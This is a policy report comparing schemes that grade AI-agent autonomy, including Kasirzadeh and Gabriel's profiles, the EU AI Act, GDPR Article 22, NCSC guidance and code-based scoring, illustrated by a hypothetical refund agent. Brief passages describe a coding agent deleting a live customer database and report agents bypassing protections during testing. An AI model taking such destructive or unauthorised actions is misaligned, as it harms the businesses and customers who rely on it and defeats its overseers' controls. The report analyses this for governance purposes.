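Bent grades five dimensions as threshold, intermediate or advanced. Because her version of autonomy includes coping with errors, a robot vacuum cleaner ranks above a trading system. The trading system, her example of threshold autonomy, operates independently within strict limits and falls back on preset responses when something goes wrong. The vacuum cleaner, which can work for long periods and return to its charger, is intermediate. It may be more resourceful, but regulators are unlikely to want to supervise it more closely than the trading system.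 Bent also gives an intermediate rating to a personal assistant that books travel and makes calls, although it asks its user to confirm significant decisions.

*Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, September 2026) is a compendium of metrics and benchmarks for the same five dimensions. In one example, an agent handles returns for an online shop by confirming that an item has arrived, restocking it and refunding the customer. The compendium includes two measures of the agent's consistency over repeated runs. Type consistency compares how often each kind of action occurs, and sequence consistency compares the order. If the agent confirms, restocks and refunds on one run, then refunds, confirms and restocks on the next, type consistency is a perfect 1 because both runs contain the same actions. Sequence consistency is 1 − 2/3, or about 0.33, because turning one sequence into the other takes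 two edits and each sequence has three actions. The order matters because if the second run stops after its first step, the shop has refunded the customer for an item that may never arrive.

A shop should want these figures before buying the agent, but they measure how well an agent works, so a regulator can't read them as amounts of agency. Lassiter and Bent place consistency under environmental interaction, so a perfectly consistent version 3 would score higher there than an erratic one, even though the consistent version is easier to supervise. Neither formula sets the value at which an agent moves from Bent's threshold level to the intermediate one.

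The table below groups each scheme's dimensions by what they mainly concern.

| Scheme | Acting without humans | Effect on the world | Goals and planning | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues (ALFUS) | Human independence | None | Mission complexity | Environmental complexity |
| Chan and colleagues | Directness of impact | Directness of impact | Goal-directedness, long-term planning | Underspecification |
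| Shavit and colleagues | Independent execution | None | Goal complexity | Environmental complexity, adaptability |
| Dung | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal-directedness, planning | Intentionality |
| Bent | Autonomy | Environmental interaction | Goal-directed behaviour | Learning and adaptation, temporal coherence (keeping track of things over time) |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |

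Every scheme has something in the first and third columns, which suggests that they agree on a core. But they define some of the same terms differently. "Autonomy" means starting to act unprompted for Dung, handling trouble for Bent, and acting without the control of a principal (the person or group the agent acts for) for Kasirzadeh and Gabriel. Other proposals use none of these headings. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) uses preference rigidity, independent operation and goal persistence, and proposes to measure them through representation engineering, a set of techniques for reading and adjusting a model's internal states.

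### Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's levels

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel designed their scheme for governance, and it is the only one in the table that explicitly grades how much an agent's environment matters to people. Three of its four dimensions are simple scales of ranked levels, and the autonomy scale adapts the SAE levels for cars.

| Level | Autonomy (A) | Goal complexity (GC) | Generality (G) |
|---|---|---|---|
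| 0 | Acts only as the principal dictates | No goal | No task in any domain |
| 1 | Automates one task; the principal directly oversees the rest | One goal, pursued fairly directly | One task, such as a single game |
| 2 | Automates several tasks; the principal stays ready to take over | One goal that takes a more complex sequence of actions | A family of related tasks, such as board games |
| 3 | Does most tasks alone; the principal has input on critical decisions | Subgoals, pursued fairly directly | Several domains that need different cognitive skills |
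| 4 | Does all tasks alone in certain circumstances; the principal oversees the rest | Many subgoals to balance and put in order, some of them hard | Most human cognitive domains |
| 5 | Does all tasks without oversight or control | Sets its own goals without limit and interprets vague ones | All human cognitive tasks |

Efficacy has its own matrix, which combines how much an agent can change its environment (its impact) with the type of environment. Constrained impact is minor, localised and temporary, intermediate impact is substantial and lasting, and comprehensive impact approaches full control. A simulated environment has controlled boundaries, and its operators can often reset it. In a mediated environment, the agent affects the outside world only through people. In a physical environment, it handles physical objects directly.

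| Environment | No impact (observes only) | Constrained impact | Intermediate impact | Comprehensive impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | E.0 | E.1 | E.2 | E.3 |
| Mediated | E.0 | E.2 | E.3 | E.4 |
| Physical | E.0 | E.3 | E.4 | E.5 |

Agents that only observe get a zero in the matrix. Every other grade can be calculated by adding a number for impact (1 for constrained, 2 for intermediate, 3 for comprehensive) to a number for the environment (0, 1 or 2). This treats a step in impact as equal to a step in environment, so an agent that controls everything in a video game gets E.3, the same as a robot that can only nudge parcels. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel present the matrix as a heuristic whose weightings may need adjustment, and they suggest adding speed, scale and reversibility.

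They publish profiles for four systems. AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go, gets A.3, E.1, GC.2 and G.1. It plays unsupervised, although people start and end the games, and it can affect only the game. ChatGPT-3.5 gets A.2, E.2, GC.3 and G.3, since it influences the world only through what people do with its answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools gets A.3, E.3, GC.4 and G.3. A Waymo driverless car gets A.4, E.4, GC.4 and G.2, because it drives itself on real roads but may ask a person for help in unusual cases.

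Kasirzadeh and Gabriel put AlphaGo a level below ChatGPT-3.5 for goal complexity, even though they cite the enormous number of possible Go games when they explain what makes a goal complex. Their levels mostly reflect how many subgoals a goal has, and AlphaGo has a single goal, winning. They also suggest several numerical measures of complexity, including the length of the tasks a system can complete, but the work of choosing and validating such measures is unfinished.

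A journal version, *Agentic profiles for effective AI governance*, followed in August 2026. Its abstract, which The Living Library reproduces, keeps the four dimensions and the profiles but describes their use in stronger terms, as "guidance for effective AI governance" rather than the 2025 abstract's "opportunity to develop governance approaches".

### An agent that deletes a live database

Suppose a company asks a coding agent to clear out old test data, and the agent deletes the live customer database instead. The agent's environment is not simulated, mediated or physical. Real customers depend on the database, no person acts between the agent's command and the deletion, and the agent touches no tangible object.

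The inspector has to force the case into one of the three rows. If the impact counts as intermediate, the grade is E.2, E.3 or E.4, depending on the row. If it counts as comprehensive, the grade could reach E.5. The closest published precedent is Claude with tools. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give it E.3 because it acts "primarily" through a mediated environment, though they note that it can affect the world more directly through calls to other software. On that precedent, the database agent would also get E.3, the same grade as a system that gives influential advice that people are free to ignore.

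To introduce efficacy, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel contrast an AI adviser that recommends trades with one that executes trades worth millions of dollars. The matrix also has no row for the second system, which is the kind a financial regulator would worry about, or for most software agents with payment or database access.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel say that environments differ in whether changes persist, whether anyone can reverse them, and what they mean for other people. Applying these criteria directly handles the database better than using the three labels. If the company can restore a complete backup within an hour, the database resembles a simulation that somebody can reset. Without a backup, it is more like the physical world. The agent's efficacy would then depend partly on the company's backups, which is reasonable for a grade that applies to the deployment, but an inspector would have to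 test the backup.

Their numerical measure of impact, empowerment, would be less helpful. It measures how much an agent's actions influence what the agent later senses, on a scale from 0 to 1 that they divide at 0.33 and 0.67. An agent that can only delete the database or leave it alone chooses between two outcomes, which is one bit of information. An agent that can set a lamp to any of sixteen brightness levels controls four bits. Empowerment depends on how many outcomes the agent can reliably bring about, not on how much damage they do.

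### The refund agent's profile

The same gap affects the refund agent, because an electronic payment is neither simulated nor physical, and in versions 2 and 3 it might not involve a clerk.

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | A.3 | E.2 | GC.2 | G.1 |
| Version 2 | A.4 | E.2 or E.3 | GC.2 | G.1 |
| Version 3 | A.5 | E.2 to E.4 | GC.2 | G.1 |

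Version 1 does most of the work alone but leaves the critical decision to the clerk, which matches A.3. Version 2 fits A.4 almost exactly, because it handles everything in certain circumstances (refunds up to $200) and a clerk oversees the rest. Version 3 is closest to A.5, since the manager who reads the log provides some oversight, but only after the refunds are paid. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel regard full autonomy as undesirable unless a system's capabilities are limited and well aligned and its effects are contained, so version 3 would attract attention even in a small shop.

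For goal complexity, all three have one goal that takes several steps. The generality grade depends on whether an inspector grades the agent as deployed or the model inside it. The deployed agent only handles refunds, so it gets G.1, but a general language model could easily get G.3.

The autonomy grades separate all three versions, which none of the three ladders for AI agents does clearly. The efficacy grades are less useful here than they should be. Version 1 is E.2 because its drafts go through a clerk before any money is paid. Version 2 would also be E.2 if the inspector followed the Claude precedent and treated payments as mediated, or E.3 if the inspector treated them as physical. For version 3, the inspector must also decide whether unlimited refunds have constrained or intermediate impact. That depends on the shop's bank balance and order volume, neither of which the matrix includes.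 Kasirzadeh and Gabriel say that building an agent into a service with hundreds of millions of users greatly raises its efficacy, but the matrix doesn't include the number of users either.

### Why the grades cannot be added up

A profile with four grades is hard to use for ranking systems in a single list by level of concern. Suppose system P has autonomy 4 and efficacy 2, system Q has autonomy 2 and efficacy 4, and the two are equal in goal complexity and generality. P could be an agent that emails investment tips without supervision, and Q could be a heavy industrial robot whose operator is ready to take over. Adding the autonomy and efficacy grades gives 6 for both systems.

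The tie depends on how the levels are numbered. Because the scales are ordinal, the autonomy levels could just as well be numbered 0, 1, 2, 3, 7 and 8. P would then total 9 and Q would still total 6. Applying the new numbers to efficacy instead would give Q 9 and P 6.

In general, let f(n) be the number attached to level n of autonomy and g(n) the number attached to level n of efficacy. P has a higher total than Q exactly when

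f(4) − f(2) > g(4) − g(2)

The ranking therefore depends on the gaps between levels, which an ordinal scale does not define. Weights do not solve this problem. Giving autonomy twice the weight of efficacy ranks P higher, but this is justified only if someone can show that one step of autonomy is worth two steps of efficacy.

Huang and colleagues had the same difficulty with ALFUS. They listed three possible designs with different grades for mission complexity, environmental complexity and human independence: 5, 5 and 5; 2, 5 and 8; and 7, 2 and 6. Each set adds up to 15, and they left open whether that total meant anything. Elsewhere they wrote that a single index was probably "over-simplified". They also noticed that averaging can hide a low score that limits the whole system. A vehicle with poor perception cannot carry out complex tactics however good its planning is, so they recommended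 using the lower of the two scores in such cases.

Scoring a system by its lowest or highest grade avoids averaging but still requires comparing levels across scales. P and Q tie under either rule, and renumbering one of the scales can break the tie. Ranking systems by autonomy first, and using efficacy only to settle ties, gives an order that renumbering doesn't change. But it would place a system with autonomy 4 that can only observe above one with autonomy 3 and comprehensive control of physical machinery, which is hard to justify.

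Without such rules, one system clearly ranks above another only if it is at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. Only three of the six pairs among Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's four published profiles pass this test. Claude with tools ranks above both ChatGPT-3.5 and AlphaGo, and Waymo ranks above AlphaGo. Waymo and Claude cannot be ranked against each other, since Waymo has more autonomy and efficacy but less generality. Adding the grades gives Waymo 14 and Claude 13, but renumbering the top three levels of generality as 5, 6 and 7 leaves Waymo at 14 and raises Claude to 15.

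Adding dimensions makes clear rankings rarer. If grades on different dimensions were independent and never tied, the probability that one of two systems is higher on all k dimensions would be 2^(1−k), which is one half for two dimensions, one in eight for four and one in sixteen for five. Real dimensions tend to rise together, so clear rankings are probably more common than this. Bent notes that a system's autonomy is closely tied to how well it understands and manipulates its environment. But adding up correlated grades would count some of the same property twice. Dung accepts that the question of which of two systems has more agency may not always have a meaningful answer.

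Many rules do not need a total. A rule could require continuous monitoring at autonomy 4 or above and a safety assessment at efficacy 4 or above. P would need the monitoring and Q the assessment. Such a rule depends only on the order of the levels, so renumbering them in the same order would change nothing. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel match controls to dimensions in roughly this way. They use autonomy mainly to decide how closely people monitor an agent, efficacy to decide which safety measures it needs, goal complexity to decide how to check that it does what people want, and generality to decide whether rules for one sector are enough. A regulator with only one inspector would still have to choose between P and Q, and would need evidence about the harm each could do or an explicit judgement about which dimension matters more.

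## How laws and regulators define autonomous systems

Outside road transport, few binding rules grade autonomy by level or across several dimensions. Some laws apply only to systems with at least a little autonomy. Others use a single threshold to divide systems into two categories, and a few list autonomy as one of several factors for officials to weigh. Governments come closest to treating autonomy as a matter of degree in non-binding guidance.

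### What counts as an AI system in the EU

Article 3(1) of the EU's AI Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" that works out from its inputs what outputs to produce. These outputs may be predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, as long as they can influence a physical or virtual environment. The Act does not list the levels of autonomy, but Recital 12, in its explanatory preamble, explains the phrase as meaning "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement".

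The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) call the level of autonomy a "necessary condition" for being an AI system, but any reasonable amount of independence is enough. The condition excludes only systems designed to work entirely under manual control. A program that does nothing until someone gives it an input still meets this condition, provided that the person doesn't specify the output exactly. An email spam filter and an agent that trades shares all night therefore both meet it.

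Most of the exclusions in the guidelines concern whether a system infers anything. The Commission excludes ordinary spreadsheets, database queries and programs that predict a shop's daily sales from past averages, although such software can run for years without human intervention. If the shop replaced its refund agent with a fixed rule that repays every return worth less than $50, the rule would pay out money with no human involved, but the Act probably would not cover it because people wrote every step. The Act does cover version 1 of the refund agent, even though a clerk issues every refund.

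The guidelines' discussion of outputs could be used to build a scale of human involvement. People evaluate a recommendation, but if the system applies it automatically, it becomes a decision, which implies a process with no human intervention. On this reading, version 1 recommends, version 3 decides, and version 2 decides up to $200 and recommends above it. But the guidelines also describe predictions as the outputs that require the least human involvement, which is hard to reconcile with decisions that require none. The difference doesn't affect whether a system meets the definition, since any of the four kinds of output is enough.

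### Duties that follow the intended purpose

Few duties apply to a system just because it counts as an "AI system" under the EU AI Act. The European Commission expects the vast majority of such systems to face no requirements under the Act. The heaviest obligations apply to high-risk systems. Some of these are products, or safety components of products, that already need a third-party safety assessment under EU law. The others are for uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruiting staff or assessing creditworthiness.

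In May 2026 the European Commission released its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) for consultation. The draft gives an important role to a system's intended purpose, meaning the use its provider describes in the instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. The draft's general principles do not mention agents or make the amount of human involvement part of the test for high risk.

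Annex III does not list issuing refunds, so none of the three refund agents is high-risk. A system that scores loan applicants is high-risk even if a bank employee spends an hour reviewing each score. The law therefore puts heavier duties on a closely supervised credit scorer than on version 3, which pays out money on its own. That makes sense if the aim is to protect people's access to credit and jobs, but ranking the systems by autonomy would not put them in the same order.

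A company should not be able to change its agent's grade by rewriting its marketing, but under the Act marketing is part of the evidence used to classify a system. The draft is meant to limit the obvious abuse. If a provider presents its system as useful for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat those uses as intended. Excluding them in the terms of service won't help if the rest of the marketing promotes them. A vendor that advertises "an agent for every customer decision" could therefore be selling a high-risk system, while a vendor that sells the same software as a "refund assistant" is not.

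The shop can also change the agent's classification by using it for something else. If it began using version 1 to decide which customers may pay in instalments, it would be assessing creditworthiness. According to the draft, a business that changes a system's purpose in this way can take on the provider's obligations. The clerk would still approve every case, so the agent's autonomy would not change.

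Human involvement does matter for an exception in Article 6(3). A system with a listed use is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it doesn't materially influence the outcome of a decision. Software that only sorts job applications into folders by file type might qualify. A system that profiles people never qualifies, which rules out most software that ranks applicants. Whether a system materially influences a decision depends on what staff do with its output, so the provider's documents alone aren't enough to determine it.

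Autonomy helps determine how much oversight a high-risk system needs. The Act requires oversight to be commensurate with the level of autonomy only for these systems, and under the 2025 guidelines, providers should consider autonomy when they design oversight measures. Nobody has yet had to comply with the high-risk rules, which an amendment to the Act postponed to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

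Some of the EU AI Act's rules already apply equally to all three versions of the refund agent. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* states that since August 2026, transparency rules have covered agents that interact with people. If the refund agent writes to customers, they should therefore know that they are dealing with an AI. The Act also prohibits harmful manipulation, which could include using manipulative techniques to talk customers out of valid claims if significant harm was reasonably likely.

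### One line for weapons and one for cars

The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems, classifies weapons by who selects their targets, so a reviewer does not have to judge how sophisticated a weapon is. In the 2023 version, a weapon is autonomous if, once someone has activated it, it can select and engage targets without further human intervention. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets, or groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A missile that steers itself and locks on to its target after launch can therefore still be semi-autonomous.

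Senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before the armed forces field it. Some systems are exempt, including operator-supervised ones that defend a crewed ship or base against attacks too fast for people to handle. These still count as autonomous, since the definition covers weapons that select their own targets even if an operator can override them. The directive also requires both kinds of weapon to allow for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it provides no scale for those levels either.

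If a machine proposes targets and an operator confirms each one within a few seconds, the weapon remains semi-autonomous on paper, so the classification can reveal little about how much judgment the operator exercises. The directive also excludes cyberspace capabilities, so it does not classify a software agent that chooses which computers to attack.

Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle travels autonomously if its equipment controls it and no individual is monitoring the vehicle or its surroundings with a view to immediate intervention. To pass the Act's self-driving test, a vehicle must also be able to travel this way safely and legally, which SAE's levels do not require. A Level 2 car, however well it steers, fails the test because its driver has to watch the road.

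Once a car passes the test, the person in the driver's seat, whom the Act calls the "user-in-charge", cannot be prosecuted for the way the car drives itself, and a company answers to the regulator for the car's behaviour. The user becomes responsible again after the car has asked them to take over and given them enough time to do so. The Act also makes it an offence to market an unauthorised vehicle in a way likely to confuse people about whether it can drive itself. This gives manufacturers a reason, which vendors of AI agents mostly lack, not to exaggerate their products' autonomy.

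The test of "with a view to immediate intervention" classifies the refund agent surprisingly well. Version 3 acts autonomously because the manager reads the log a day late and cannot intervene. Version 1 does not, because the clerk controls the payment. Version 2 is autonomous for a $150 refund but not for a $250 one, so it has no single classification, as with the Sheridan and Verplank scale. However, a yes-or-no test can treat the two kinds of payment as separate cases.

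### "Solely" automated decisions

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) draws a similar line for decisions about people. Article 22 gives a person the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company may still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract with the person, the law authorises them, or the person has explicitly consented. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the result.

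A company could try to get around the word "solely" by putting a human at the end of the process. The EU's Court of Justice considered a version of this in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. The applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA outlined its method but kept the weights secret, and argued that it only supplied information and that its business partners made the decisions.

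The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to a refusal almost every time. The judges also worried that treating only the lender as the decision-maker would leave a gap in protection, because the agency would escape Article 22 and the lender could not explain a score it had not calculated.

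After SCHUFA, the test depends on how much the machine actually influences the decision. Influence is a better thing to test, but it is a matter of degree, and the court set no numerical threshold for "strongly". A lender that follows the score 99% of the time presumably meets the test, but it is much less clear whether one that follows it 70% of the time does.

European data protection authorities said in 2018 guidance that a token human gesture does not stop a decision from counting as solely automated, and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 similarly treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, but it permits more such decisions than EU law does, subject to safeguards.

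Assuming that the shop has customers in the EU, the refund agent fares as follows.

| Test | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI system (AI Act) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| High-risk (AI Act) | No | No | No |
| Solely automated decision (GDPR) | No, if the clerk really decides | Yes up to $200; above that, no if the clerk really decides | Yes |
| Legal or similarly significant effect (GDPR) | Depends on the customer's loss | Depends on the customer's loss | Depends on the customer's loss |

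The entry for version 1 is conditional because, if the clerk approved every draft unread, the shop would struggle to show that a person made the decisions. SCHUFA involved two separate companies, so it doesn't settle what happens when the clerk and the agent are in the same shop. The 2018 guidance covers that situation directly.

Under Version 2, the agent can refuse a $900 claim without asking anyone, unless the shop's code handles refusals separately, because a refusal is in effect a $0 refund and falls below the $200 limit. That limit protects the shop's money, but Article 22 protects the customer, for whom the refusal is the decision that matters. None of the autonomy scales reveals this problem, and neither would a grade based on how much the agent may spend.

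Most refund decisions are probably not significant enough for Article 22 to apply. The GDPR's examples of significant decisions are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and hiring without human intervention. Losing $15 on a toaster is much less serious, though losing $900 might be comparable for someone who needs it for rent. A lawyer could also argue that refusing a refund has legal effects when consumer law entitles the buyer to one, but a wrong refusal doesn't take away that entitlement.

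Even where people have the right to contest a decision, doing so may be hard. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) brings together four UK regulators, for competition, financial conduct, data protection and communications. *The Future of Agentic AI*, its March 2026 paper on possible developments, says users may find it difficult to contest decisions such as the denial of a refund, because agents risk becoming "black boxes".

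### Autonomy as one factor among several

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, the kind that underlies most agents. If such a model poses "systemic risk", its provider must assess and reduce the risks. The Act presumes that a model has the capabilities that put it in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The Commission can also designate a model below this threshold, after considering the criteria in Annex XIII.

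Annex XIII lists seven points, including the model's size, its training data and its number of users. Autonomy appears in point (e), which covers tests of what the model can do, along with the number of tasks it can perform, its ability to learn new ones and the tools it has access to. The Commission says the level of autonomy or tool use "can be decisive" in a designation. Annex XIII does not assign weights to the points, set a threshold for autonomy or specify how to measure it.

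Without weights, an official who thinks that autonomy matters more than size has to argue for that view, which avoids the false precision of adding up ordinal grades. But a company can't predict the result, and two officials could reasonably disagree about the same model.

"Autonomy" also has a different meaning here because it describes a model rather than a deployment. Annex XIII presumably refers to how well the model could operate alone if someone let it, which this report calls a capability. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025) supports this reading, as it summarises the Act as regulating AI systems by their risks and general-purpose models by their capabilities.

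The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, which providers can use to show that they comply with the AI Act, separates a model's capabilities from the conditions of its use. Its safety and security chapter lists operating autonomously and planning over long periods among the capabilities providers should consider. Access to tools and the degree of human oversight appear in a separate list of risk sources. The code also expects providers to test a model with software and tools similar to those it will use once deployed. But providers define their own risk tiers, so the same degree of autonomy could trigger different safeguards at different companies.

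The Commission describes its thinking on agents as preliminary. Its AI Office has invited bids for technical help with evaluating agents' safety and security, which suggests it expects to need better measurements than it has.

### Guidance that lets organisations choose the level

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on AI agents on 20 August 2026, which formal guidance will replace. *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the advice followed several incidents in which AI models did things nobody had authorised.

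The NCSC says an organisation should first decide how much autonomy an agent needs, before choosing any controls. Heaton (2026), in *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own*, calls this treating autonomy as "a dial, not a default". The organisation then decides how much human involvement to require, based on what could happen if the agent misbehaves.

The advice uses three terms common in military writing to describe human involvement. According to Turner, in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, a human in the loop approves actions before they happen, a human on the loop watches and can intervene, and an agent with humans out of the loop runs without human review. Heaton, a consultant, summarises the same advice differently. He writes that with a human in the loop, the agent only makes suggestions and the human acts on them, while an agent that needs human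 approval for every step already counts as "on the loop". Turner's account matches the usual meaning, but the disagreement shows how easily two inspectors could classify the same agent differently.

In Turner's terms, version 1 of the refund agent has a human in the loop. Version 2 has a human in the loop for refunds above $200 but not below. In version 3, the human is out of the loop, or close to it, because a manager reviews the refunds too late to stop any of them. The three terms sort these versions much as the yes-or-no tests do, but they would put a fourth version, in which the manager watched refunds live and could block them, in a separate category.

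The NCSC also has a four-level ladder for network access, which Heaton describes. At level 1 the agent can reach the whole internet. At level 2 it can reach only an approved list of destinations, and at level 3 only the service that runs the AI model. At level 4 it has no outside access, and the model runs locally. Higher levels mean tighter restrictions, so the numbering runs opposite to most scales of autonomy. A second ladder grades how well the agent's computer is isolated from other work.

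Levels on these ladders are easy to check because an engineer can read them from the network settings. They measure what an agent could reach if it went wrong, which is part of its efficacy, but not who approves its actions. All three versions of the refund agent would probably be at level 2, since each needs the order records and version 1's clerk presumably uses the same payment system as the others. Heaton adds that limiting an agent to reading does not make it safe, because an agent that reads private data, receives text from strangers and can contact outside addresses could leak that data.

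Mascellino reports that organisations should regularly reassess whether an agent's autonomy is proportionate to their own tolerance for risk. This is reasonable for cybersecurity, where the organisation usually suffers from its own mistakes. It is less suitable for the refund agent's customers, because a shop might tolerate a high rate of wrong refusals when each one saves it money.

Other agencies have preferred a limit on use to a graded scale. In joint guidance issued on 1 May, the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) and its international partners advise organisations to use agentic AI only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. A shop that followed this advice would have to decide whether moving customers' money is low-risk before considering whether a clerk should approve each payment.

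Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its voluntary Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. The framework separates an agent's autonomy from the range of actions it can take, much as Feng and colleagues separate autonomy from agency. An organisation judges whether a use is suitable by considering factors such as access to sensitive data, whether the agent can change records or only read them, and whether its actions can be undone. The organisation then sets checkpoints where a human must approve the agent's actions, particularly before high-stakes or irreversible steps. For the refund agent, the shop would have to consider whether it can recover a wrong payment, which neither the Article 3(1) definition nor Article 22 requires.

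The EU's advisers have moved in a similar direction. In November 2026, the Commission's scientific advisers and its ethics group published a joint statement. Its abstract, as reported in DG Humana's *When advisers say AI must protect human agency* (2026), calls for stronger testing and oversight of deployments that are "high-risk, highly autonomous or difficult to reverse". Because the conditions are joined by "or", version 3 could need stronger oversight for its autonomy alone, although it carries no high-risk duties under the AI Act. The statement is advice, and "highly" would need a definition before the principle could become a rule.

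According to the law firm Ashurst, a March paper from the DRCF, a group of UK regulators, describes five levels of autonomy, from lowest to highest: tool, assistant, operator, collaborator and autonomous actor. The top two are still mostly theoretical. On the names alone, version 1 looks like an assistant and version 3 like an operator. MLex's *Challenges linked to agentic AI outpace existing oversight, say UK regulators* (2026) reports that firms have called for outcome-based rules tied to different levels of autonomy.

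### Responsibility at every level

UK regulators have been firmer about who is responsible for an agent than about how to grade it. They hold that existing law applies to agents and that an organisation cannot shift its legal responsibilities onto its software. A&O Shearman's *DRCF paper on the future of agentic AI* reports that the DRCF's March paper already confirmed that duties of transparency, fairness and accountability continue to apply. On 30 October 2026, the four regulators issued a joint statement on how existing rules apply to personal AI agents (DRCF, *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy*, 2026). In a letter to ministers on 16 November, the DRCF's members set out what they expect of firms that bring such agents to market (DRCF, 2026).

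The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, made enquiries with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute about agents that reportedly bypassed protections during testing. Richard Nevinson, its director of technology regulation, said afterwards that an agent's autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance" (quoted in Neely, 2026, *AI agents*). The ICO has not found anyone in breach. It has opened a call for evidence to shape guidance and a statutory code on agentic AI, and it concedes that current ways of training models are technically hard to reconcile with data protection law.

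Research from the competition regulator puts it slightly differently, concluding that greater autonomy "also brings greater responsibility" (quoted in Lewis Silkin's *The DRCF's quiet warning to businesses on agentic AI*, 2026). The two positions are compatible if responsibility includes both answering for errors and working to prevent them. The shop is answerable for a wrong refusal in all three versions, so the grade doesn't affect whether a customer can complain. But a shop that runs version 3 has to do more to prevent wrong refusals, because no clerk will catch them. Lewis Silkin also relays the DRCF's warning that a single retail assistant could concern all four regulators at once, so the shop may have to satisfy four bodies with different views of what doing more requires.

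The United States has no federal scale for agents either. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced its agent standards initiative in February 2026. Its early work covers security, how agents prove their identity and permissions, and how agents from different companies can work together. In January 2026, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked for comments on agent security and broadly described agent systems as those that can plan and take autonomous actions affecting real systems. That description covers versions 2 and 3 and arguably version 1, but does not rank them.

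NIST's work on identity could still help with grading, since an inspector needs a reliable record of which agent issued a refund and what it had permission to do. A more direct proposal is before Congress. According to CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says*, Senator Mark Warner wants a federal registry of trusted agents and a requirement that autonomous bots behave like fiduciaries, who have a legal duty to put their clients' interests first. The refund agent's duty would depend on whether its client is the shop or the customer, since they want opposite things from it.

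## Scoring a system from its code and permissions

An inspector who has the refund agent's source code can learn which tools it may call, where it runs, when it waits for a person and what it logs, all without running it. Reading code takes fewer resources than running tests and doesn't risk letting a badly built agent do damage.

In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) developed a method for scoring a system's autonomy by reading its code. They tried it on applications built with AutoGen, an open-source framework for assembling agents from language models. AutoGen suits this method because developers control much of an agent's behaviour through a few named settings.

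### Five attributes and the settings behind them

The method scores five attributes of a system. Two of them, actions and environment, make up its impact. The other three, orchestration (how the agents' exchanges are organised and when they end), human involvement and observability, make up its oversight. Each attribute gets a lower, middle or higher score. A higher score always means more autonomy, so a higher score for observability means people can see less.

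| Attribute | What the rater looks for | Lower | Middle | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Code execution | Off | Off, but instructions tell the agent to call functions | Not switched off |
| Environment | Docker container and web browser | In a container, no browser configured | In a container, browser configured | Outside a container |
| Orchestration | Limit on rounds or automatic replies | One at most | More than one | No limit |
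| Human in the loop | Human-input mode | Always | Only about when to stop, or mixed | Never |
| Observability | Display and logging code | A display for users | Logs or similar records | Neither |

A Docker container is a walled-off space on a computer, and a program inside it cannot directly alter the machine it runs on.

Three researchers scored ten applications and then agreed on final scores. GPT-Academic got the highest score for actions, environment and orchestration because it can run any code, outside a container, with no limit on rounds. But its score for human involvement was the lowest, since it always consults its user. Langflow has the same three high scores and never consults anyone. A single total would obscure that difference, which is probably the one that would matter most to a regulator.

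Some settings are only loose proxies for the properties being scored. The definition of the lowest environment score requires limits on internet access, but the rater only checks for a container with no browser configured, and AutoGen's containers can reach the internet by default. An agent set to "always" consult a human may continue without human input after a delay if its developer gave it an automatic reply.

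Default settings strongly affect a system's score under this method. A system gets the highest score for actions if its developer leaves the code-execution setting unchanged. Cihon and colleagues found that most developers kept AutoGen's defaults, although one project, Composio, consistently overrode them to run code outside a container. A regulator might therefore achieve more by persuading a few framework makers to choose cautious defaults than by inspecting thousands of applications.

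### Why raters disagreed most about actions

The three raters' overall agreement was 0.64 on Fleiss' kappa, a counterpart of Cohen's kappa for more than two raters. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. By attribute, kappa was 0.67 for orchestration, 0.65 for human involvement, 0.60 for environment, 0.47 for observability and 0.30 for actions. All six values are below the 0.80 that Caban proposes for a related statistic when scores are used to decide deployment or compliance.

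The result for actions is the most awkward, since what a system can do largely determines how much harm it can cause. Cihon and colleagues explain that AutoGen's settings only partly determine what an agent can do, because developers also write their own tools and add other frameworks. For example, a developer could switch off code execution and then add a custom tool that runs any command it receives. Two raters could then score the system differently if only one of them noticed the tool.

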